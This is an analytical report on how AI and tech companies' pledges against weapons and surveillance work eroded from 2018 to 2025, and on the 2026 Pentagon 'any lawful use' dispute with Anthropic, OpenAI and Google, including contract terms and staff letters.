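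## AI pledges on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2025

From 2018, several technology companies promised not to supply certain AI products to armies or the police, most of them after protests by employees or the public. By February 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all loosened their limits on military or intelligence work, and no government had publicly given them an ultimatum.

### Google and Project Maven

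Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that uses AI to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Google won a contract for it in September 2017 and worked through a contractor called ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Journalists revealed Google's part in March 2018.

About 3,000 employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it.

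The Google employees also answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. They wrote that this made the work no less risky for Google, which depended on public trust and on attracting talented staff (Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the letter in full). So they wanted Google to refuse the work even if refusing would not stop it.

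On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew its Maven contract. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). The contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept reported that Google had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Employees had therefore persuaded the company to give up a substantial business. But Google kept working on Maven until March 2019 and had not promised to avoid other military AI projects.

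Google published its AI Principles later that June, listing four applications it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

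This was much less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It's not clear that the principles would have ruled out Maven, which Google had described as non-offensive, and Google did not specify which surveillance norms it meant. For uses outside the four bans, it would consider, among other things, whether its technology was "unique or more generally available". That test gave Google less reason to withhold a product when its rivals sold something similar.

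### Who took over the work

The military kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, and another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven.

Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft began $30 million of Maven-related work in 2019 and Amazon began $20 million in 2020. Neither company had joined Google in refusing such work. Amazon's Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

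Palantir, a data analysis company, eventually took Google's place and became Maven's main supplier. The ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to a CSIS think-tank analysis, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Pentagon later certified Palantir as the only possible supplier of Maven's main software platform, according to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. Palantir was much harder to replace than Google had been in 2018.

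Some people in the project thought Google's refusal did harm. In August 2021, a US drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed resistance at Google for delaying technology that, in the member's view, would have saved them. Better image analysis could plausibly save civilians, but this claim is hard to accept because Google had worked on Maven until its contract ended, other companies had taken over, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time.

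Google kept its weapons ban on its own for almost seven years, although its rivals were willing to do the work throughout. In the earlier game theory model, a company refuses alone only if it values staying out for its own sake, and Google's employees had given it a reason to do so.

### The facial recognition pauses of June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, in May 2020, and protests against police brutality spread across the United States. Critics had long warned that facial recognition made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces and could help the police track protesters. Between 8 and 11 June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling it.

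| Company | What it would not do | Duration | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offer general-purpose facial recognition software | No end date | Support for existing clients |
| Amazon | Let the police use its facial recognition technology | One year, later "until further notice" | Use by groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children |
| Microsoft | Sell facial recognition to US police departments | Until there is a national law | Sales to other customers |

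IBM went furthest, withdrawing its facial recognition product rather than refusing one kind of customer. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, also told Congress that IBM opposed using any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, Fortune (2020) reported. IBM continued to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Microsoft gave up the least. Its president, Brad Smith, said it had not been selling facial recognition technology to the police, according to Michigan Public (2020).

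Amazon said it hoped a one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition software "might give Congress enough time" to write rules. Congress did not write them, and in May 2021 the company extended the pause indefinitely (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021).

Outsiders have found it hard to check whether Amazon kept its promise. Six days after the announcement, Gomez (2020), a member of Congress, asked the company how it would carry out the pause and complained that it had largely ignored his earlier questions. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, the Amazon software in question. Neither the department nor Amazon would say whether the project involved facial recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*.

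A former employee then alleged in a UK lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition services to British law enforcement. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported that Amazon said it had kept its word and did not let the police use Rekognition's face comparison feature. That statement is narrower than the 2020 announcement, because Rekognition can also detect and analyse faces without comparing them.

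The wording of IBM's pledge also mattered. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics system that would let police and immigration officers match photographs of faces. IBM replied that the system was neither general-purpose facial recognition nor mass surveillance. Microsoft, by contrast, barred US police departments in 2024 from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

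The three pledges did little to keep facial recognition from the police, who could still buy it from specialist vendors such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia. This may have helped the pledges last, since a government has little reason to pressure Amazon when other suppliers already meet its needs.

### The robot makers' letter of 2022

In October 2022 six companies promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help anyone else do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised to review customers' plans when possible, and said they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves. Ghost Robotics did not sign. A year earlier, its four-legged robot had appeared at a US military trade show with a rifle on its back.

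The letter set up no independent check on the signatories. The best-known evidence on compliance concerns Unitree, a Chinese company. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed robot dogs carrying rifles during an exercise in Cambodia, and news reports identified Unitree models among them. Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military.

That may be true, because Unitree sells its robots to the public and a buyer can add a gun. A robot maker usually loses control of its product once it is sold, so it can keep its promise and still fail to prevent armed use. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers has more control, but one that publishes a model for anyone to download has even less than Unitree.

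### How four AI developers loosened their policies

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The revised policy still barred customers from using its services to "develop or use weapons", but dropped the broader military ban. OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

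OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and said it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work, according to Verdict. The complaint is fair, because the ban could cover anything an army does, including protecting its computers, but OpenAI could have made an exception for cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban.

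Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new wording seemed to allow it to support military operations as long as it was not developing a weapon. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

Anthropic left its general policy in place and wrote exceptions into government contracts. In June 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations would still apply to those agencies. Anthropic justified the exceptions by citing benefits such as combating human trafficking and giving diplomats early warning of military activity.

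That November, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. According to CSIS, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to offer its models on those networks. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations. The company had therefore made considerable concessions before it refused further ones.

Meta's rules for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited use for warfare and espionage. In November 2024 Meta said that US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama anyway. It argued that the US and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard.

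Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older version of Llama. Meta could do little to enforce its ban on military use against them. In practice, the ban mostly restrained American agencies and contractors, because they were the ones likely to obey it.

Google was the last to change its policy, removing its list of four forbidden applications on 4 February 2025. The list had still been on its website on 30 January (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). Google still promised to respect international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks, but it did not replace its specific bans on weapons and surveillance. A spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about either.

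In Google's *Responsible AI*, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, almost as widespread as mobile phones. They also cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security.

The spread of AI is a weak reason for Google to drop its weapons ban. The ban covered only technologies whose main purpose or implementation was to injure people, so Google could probably have sold the Pentagon a general-purpose model without breaking it. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose" (Urwin 2026, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*).

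### Why the policies changed

Money was probably part of the reason. Palantir's Maven contract showed how large the military market had become. OpenAI first said its new policy was meant to be clearer, then added that it wanted to pursue some national security work. Meta's commercial motive is less direct because it gave Llama away, but government use could help make Llama a standard.

But Google had known in 2018 that Maven might bring in $250 million a year, and it left the project anyway. By 2025 it had also become less willing to give in to its employees. Urwin recounts that in April 2024 Google fired 50 people after protests over its ties to the Israeli government, and that Pichai told staff the company was a business and not a place to debate politics. The staff pressure that had led Google to adopt the AI Principles therefore gave it less reason to keep them.

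The companies may also have been following each other. OpenAI loosened its policy first, then Anthropic, Meta and Google, all within thirteen months. However, companies responding separately to better models and growing demand could have produced a similar sequence. OpenAI was not following any of the other three, although its partner Microsoft was already a major defence contractor.

The evidence that rivals mattered is strongest for Google. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that many organisations and governments were developing AI for fields including national security. They also said Google would consider whether a project relied on "widely-available technology", much as it had in 2018.

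Google and Meta both cited geopolitics. Their executives may well have believed what they wrote, but patriotism is also a more attractive reason to give in public than revenue. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army used Maven, a project Google's staff had opposed, to help Ukraine defend itself. The Army passed the Ukrainians 267 potential targets on the busiest day, according to Kraus. Yet Google kept its bans for almost three more years. Competition with China is a reason to work more closely with the US military, but it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its ban on surveillance that violates international norms.

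There is little evidence of direct government pressure. When OpenAI changed its policy, the Pentagon was still tentatively exploring large language models. The Intercept reported that two months earlier, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said most available AI products were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made their changes under President Biden. In October 2024 Biden told national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, which gave companies a more eager customer but did not threaten them.

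It is harder to judge whether government pressure led Google to drop its bans. Google dropped them two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, while the Justice Department was asking a court to break up parts of the company in an antitrust case. Google had an obvious reason to please the new administration, but there is no public evidence that any official asked for the change.

AI companies gave up their broad limits on military work before the 2026 threats, so the threats cannot explain that change. At most, they explain what happened to the narrower limits that remained, such as those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some companies might have dropped those without being threatened. A pact to resist government ultimatums would not have saved the earlier pledges, because no government had issued one.

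## The Pentagon's terms and the AI companies' responses in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept an "any lawful use" clause, and Anthropic refused. Hours after the deadline, OpenAI, which had just said it shared Anthropic's red lines, announced an agreement that contained the clause. By 1 May eight companies, not including Anthropic, had agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

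### The demand and Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform the department's staff use to access AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the August findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From 4 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

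In a Department of War memorandum on 9 January, Hegseth made the clause department policy and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put it into every contract for AI services. He also made suppliers easier to replace by telling managers to buy systems whose components another company could swap without the main contractor's help. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. A supplier was therefore unlikely to sway the department by warning that its model was unreliable.

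In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He said Anthropic had offered to help with research on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic's objection could lapse as models improve, although Amodei did not say who would decide that they were good enough.

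His argument about surveillance was mainly legal. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a model can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life, for millions of people. An "any lawful use" clause would therefore allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

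Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). His reply did not address Amodei's point about buying data, which is legal. A former head of Project Maven said he sympathized more with Anthropic than he had with Google in 2018, and called Anthropic's red lines reasonable.

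The Pentagon had a better argument about what might happen during an operation. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but no commander would want to call a supplier for an exception during combat.

In early January, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir, through which the military used Claude, whether the model had been used in the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with its partners beyond routine technical matters, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use. Michael was still alarmed. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wondered what would happen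 if the model refused a request during the next raid, when the military had no alternative to it. He objected partly to Anthropic's limits and partly to depending on a single supplier, and he could fix the second problem by signing up others.

### xAI's acceptance and the February ultimatum

The other three companies supplied models for the Pentagon's unclassified systems and were negotiating over classified ones. On 15 February an official told Axios that one of them had accepted the clause and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. Four days later a source told Axios that the company that had accepted was xAI. Its founder, Elon Musk, had mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approach to safety.

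By 23 February xAI had signed an agreement for classified use of its model, Grok, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Officials hoped to use this deal, and one they expected with Google, to pressure Anthropic, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Pervy Racist Chatbot in Line to Be Used*. But it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude, and defence officials admitted that replacing Claude with any model would be very difficult.

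Officials' claims about the remaining two companies were hard to verify. On 23 February a source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close" to a deal. The next day, Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* quoted an official as saying that the other leading developers were close to an agreement. An official negotiating with several companies has an incentive to tell each one that the others are about to sign.

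Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The court based its findings about the meeting on an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" such concerns, and that vendors would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

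Hegseth was in effect telling Anthropic that it was replaceable, which was only partly true that day. Claude was still the only model running in classified systems, and the one rival to have signed had done so about a day earlier. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also made little sense against an easily replaced company, and Amodei pointed out the contradiction between calling Claude a security risk and calling it essential. Hegseth's claim that other vendors had never raised these concerns was soon out of date, because OpenAI raised them with the Pentagon that same week.

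On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to them. He added that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, the company would help it move to another provider. This offer weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, since the difficulty of switching was one of the Pentagon's main reasons to compromise, but it also made the refusal harder to portray as sabotage.

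### How OpenAI reached an agreement in three days

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Michael on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. Within a day, Altman and Michael had drafted a rough framework, according to *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, for which Frenkel, Metz and Barnes interviewed a dozen people with knowledge of the negotiations. Under the framework, OpenAI would accept use for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon would let the company build technical safeguards into its systems.

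On the evening of 26 February, Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic and that the dispute was now "an issue for the whole industry". He also said OpenAI would see whether it could reach a deal for classified work that fitted its principles. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* noted that such a deal could let OpenAI replace Anthropic. The memo was accurate, but it did not promise that OpenAI would refuse the clause, and OpenAI accepted it within about a day.

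On Friday the Pentagon and Anthropic came close to a compromise. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the last disagreement was about commercial data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on commercial data bought in bulk. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was in a meeting. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation.

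At 10 p.m., Altman was on the phone with Michael settling the final details of OpenAI's agreement, which he announced that night. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff earlier that day that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do something it refused to do. Another OpenAI official said at the same meeting that Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly through his blog posts. Frenkel and colleagues also concluded that personal dislike was one reason the talks with Anthropic failed, and that Michael preferred Altman.

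### Did OpenAI calm the dispute or weaken Anthropic?

OpenAI said that it had kept its red lines and wanted to de-escalate the Pentagon's conflict with AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. Metz reports in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that Altman had also urged the Pentagon not to designate Anthropic. In remarks that AI News reprinted, Altman said OpenAI had earlier turned down classified work that Anthropic accepted, so it had not been pursuing these contracts for long.

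Critics thought that OpenAI had undercut Anthropic. Before the agreement, a commentary in Just Security had warned that undercutting Anthropic would destroy what credibility AI companies' safety commitments still had. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accused his employer of "window dressing" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, the blogger thezvi believed that Altman meant to calm things down, but worried that the Pentagon could use OpenAI's willingness to sign as cover for trying to destroy Anthropic.

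The timing supports the critics. Michael already had a framework with OpenAI when he had to decide whether to give Anthropic more time. Without it, breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon's only established supplier for classified work, would have left only Grok as a substitute a day before the US attacked Iran.

Other evidence suggests that the talks might have failed anyway. President Trump told Hegseth on Friday morning that he had already written a post ordering agencies to drop Anthropic, and he published it more than an hour before the deadline. The Pentagon also apparently still wanted Claude even with OpenAI signed up. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, so OpenAI had not replaced it in practice. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

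Three kinds of evidence would help settle the question. The Pentagon's internal messages from 25 to 27 February might show whether Michael would have extended the deadline without OpenAI. Comparing the Pentagon's last drafts to the two companies would show whether Anthropic rejected terms that OpenAI accepted or never received them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), the Pentagon had offered Anthropic some of its own wording that week, but the company thought the department could set the limits aside when it wished. Finally, a record of what OpenAI's safeguards have blocked would help test its claim to have kept its red lines, since that claim depends on the safeguards.

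Based on public information, OpenAI probably weakened Anthropic's position, whatever it intended. Hegseth had announced the designation almost five hours before Altman finalised the agreement, so OpenAI could have helped Anthropic by refusing to sign until he withdrew it. Instead, OpenAI asked him to reconsider and signed the agreement.

Altman said OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if its deal led to de-escalation between the Pentagon and the industry, and that if it didn't, people would go on calling the company rushed and careless. The deal did not bring de-escalation for Anthropic, which Hegseth formally designated on 3 March. Later companies signed without a public ultimatum, which might count as de-escalation, or might only mean that they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

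OpenAI's customers and staff reacted quickly to the agreement. Some users urged others to leave ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. Anthropic had failed to get a similar promise three days earlier. The backlash may have improved OpenAI's terms, but it came too late to stop the agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, whose resignation from OpenAI became public on 7 March, wrote that the two red lines "deserved more deliberation than they got".

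### What the staff letter could and could not do

In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees tried to remove each company's fear that the other would give in. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company and verified that signers were current employees.

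Axios counted the signatures on the evening Amodei refused. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* gave a count the next day, when about half the signers were anonymous. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands* gave a count for the following Monday.

| Date | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | More than 160 | More than 40 |
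| 27 February | Almost 400 | More than 50 |
| 2 March | 691 | 96 |
| 10 March | Nearly 900 across both companies | |

About half of these people signed only after OpenAI had made its deal. The 96 signers at OpenAI were roughly 1% of its staff or a little more, because it had fewer than 10,000 employees. The share at Google was well under 1%, because its parent company employs nearly 200,000 people, although far fewer of them build AI models. Roughly 4,000 Google employees eventually signed the 2018 petition against Project Maven, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

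Each company could learn from the letter that some of its rival's staff opposed the Pentagon's demand. But to decide whether to refuse, it needed to know what its rival's chief executive would sign, and the employees could not tell it. Altman and Michael had probably already drafted their framework by the time the letter had about 200 signatures. The signers asked their leaders to "continue to refuse", apparently unaware of how far the talks had gone.

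The letter also did not commit its signers to any action. The passages that news outlets quoted contain no threat to resign or stop work if a company accepted the clause. The letter addressed only Google and OpenAI, and xAI had already signed with the Pentagon. In either of the games described earlier, a company has little to gain from refusing once a capable rival has accepted. The letter still had a chance of working because Grok was not a full replacement for Claude, and if Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon would have had no good replacement.

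Workers sent other letters that week. According to The Decoder, more than 100 of Google's AI staff asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same two red lines. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* described another letter from worker groups that included Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and the Alphabet Workers Union. MeriTalk reported that employees of OpenAI, IBM, Slack and other companies asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation. OpenAI employees could sign that last letter without disagreeing with management, because Altman also opposed the designation.

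### Google's agreement and the eight companies

Before the ultimatum, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice. It had advanced in the contest, but told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing, citing a lack of resources. Bloomberg reviewed records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

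The contest continued after Google withdrew. xAI was competing, and OpenAI was on another company's team, where its models would translate voice commands into digital instructions. Google also kept its reason quiet, and the public learned of the withdrawal only in late April, so the refusal couldn't encourage rivals who didn't know about it to refuse as well.

On 27 April more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. Google's staff had asked for two red lines in February. They now argued that red lines were not enough, because Google would not be able to see how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet.

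Google signed an agreement for classified work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement covered "any lawful government purpose" and included a statement that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The letter almost certainly came too late to matter. Google seems to have decided that it would sell a general-purpose model to an army but would not build a particular weapon.

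Google was also investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a reason to want Anthropic to survive the dispute. It still took the kind of contract that Anthropic had refused.

On the morning of 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, to use their AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies were still finalising their contracts. Michael said the group included infrastructure companies and open-source providers as well as developers of proprietary models, so not all eight could have replaced Claude.

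Michael said the department had learned that relying on one partner was "irresponsible" and now had "diversity of supply". In March he had said that he wanted all the companies on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy. This aim is sensible for a military, which cannot let a critical system depend on one company's solvency or goodwill. But redundancy also weakens the bargaining position of every company that signed, because if OpenAI later objects to a use, the Pentagon can turn to Google. The next refusal will therefore disrupt the Pentagon less than Anthropic's did.

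Anthropic regained some importance in April when it announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities that its rivals lacked. News reports soon said that the National Security Agency was using Mythos despite the ban, and Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on it. The government could replace Anthropic as a supplier of general-purpose models, but apparently much less easily as the supplier of Mythos.

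### How the model's predictions fared

The timing fits the game theory model's prediction that a joint refusal would fail quickly where several companies could meet the same demand. An official reported the first acceptance 37 days after Hegseth's memorandum, and the eight-company announcement came 16 weeks after it. However, it's doubtful that all four companies were ever refusing. There is no public sign that xAI resisted the clause, and if it had no objection, its case is weak evidence of how joint refusals break down. OpenAI and Google are better evidence, because both signed after stating objections.

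The order of acceptances also fits the prediction that a state will win over the least committed company first, although the Pentagon was negotiating with all of them and may not have planned the order. The prediction that early acceptors get better terms is harder to check, because xAI's terms are not public. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety software, while Google, which signed two months later, agreed to let the government request changes to its safety settings. This difference fits the prediction, but OpenAI was negotiating in a week when the Pentagon urgently needed a second supplier and OpenAI's own staff were in revolt, which could explain the difference just as well.

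Publicity about one company's acceptance did not consistently hurry the next. Officials made xAI's acceptance public within days, and OpenAI signed four days after that news. Google then took two months, even though OpenAI's deal was front-page news. The deadline Hegseth had set for Anthropic probably did more than publicity to hurry OpenAI.

The evidence on penalties fits the model least well. The model predicted that even a modest penalty could break up a joint refusal, but xAI accepted the clause before the public threats, and the only company the Pentagon punished was Anthropic, the one that kept refusing. Losing its $200 million contract was a minor penalty for Anthropic, whose 2026 revenue was expected to be $18 billion or more (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). The threat that every defence contractor would have to stop dealing with it was more serious, but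 Anthropic still refused. The punishment may have influenced other companies, but none has said that it did.

The model also predicted that legal protection from punishment would not be enough to sustain a joint refusal. By the time the court ruled for Anthropic in August, all eight companies had made their agreements, and the judge left the Pentagon free to buy from any of them.

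## What the Pentagon contracts forbid and who can enforce it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they oppose the use of their models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But their terms with the Pentagon differ in what they forbid and in whether the company could detect or stop a forbidden use. Anthropic had the strictest bans but almost no way to enforce them. OpenAI accepted looser bans and says its own software enforces them. Google seems to have obtained neither strict bans nor a way to enforce them, although outsiders know its terms only from press reports.

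### Three versions of the same red lines

None of the three companies has published a full contract. The best evidence on Anthropic's terms comes from its lawsuit against the government. OpenAI has published a few clauses and its explanation of them. The reported details of Google's deal come from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, and the full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google told Bloomberg only that it had amended its contract and would give the Pentagon access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

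| | Anthropic's former terms | OpenAI's published terms | Google's terms, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Possibly nothing; the models "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
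| Does the ban go beyond existing law? | Yes, for both uses | Not for weapons; probably for purchased data on Americans | Apparently not in a binding way |
| Who sees the use? | The government, but not Anthropic | OpenAI, by its own account | Not public |
| Who can stop it? | Anthropic had no technical means | OpenAI's safety software, if it may block lawful uses | Google has no veto over lawful operations and must adjust its safety settings on request |
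| What happens on breach? | Anthropic could complain that the customer broke the contract | OpenAI says it could end the contract | Not public |

Anthropic's terms will soon matter less because, in September 2026, the Pentagon was close to moving its remaining classified work to other suppliers (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Outsiders know even less about the agreements of most of the other companies that signed in May. *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (Emirates 24/7) reports that one of them, unnamed, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

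### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic's policy for military work banned two uses, whether or not they were legal, but the company relied on its customers to comply. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring software could not block anything.

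In March, thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* had described a much stronger system, in which filters could refuse requests and Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. The court's account is more reliable, because the government did not dispute it and thezvi relied partly on private sources. Claude may still have declined some requests because of its training.

In court, Anthropic stressed that it had no access to models it had already delivered. This helped its case, because the government had defended the supply-chain-risk designation largely by claiming that the company had a back door into those models. The government later retreated from that claim. But without access, Anthropic also could not police its own red lines.

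If the military had crossed one of those lines, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak or from a partner such as Palantir, since a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has few other ways to find out. This helps explain the dispute over Anthropic's alleged question to Palantir about the Maduro raid.

### What OpenAI's clauses forbid

When OpenAI announced its first pilot programme with the Pentagon in 2025, it wrote that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. The February 2026 agreement instead lets the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. The Pentagon decides what its operations require, and OpenAI has not specified the protocols.

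The weapons clause forbids using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control in a given case, this restriction does not apply. The clause also forbids using the model to make other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules.

The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, points out that the directive does not define "appropriate" and that the government calls it a flexible term. A Pentagon lawyer could also argue that requiring human judgment is different from requiring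 human control, in which case the contract's limit might rarely apply.

The clause still gives OpenAI grounds to object if the department breaks its own rules. But it is much weaker than Anthropic's ban, which would have applied even to a fully autonomous weapon that the Pentagon had properly approved.

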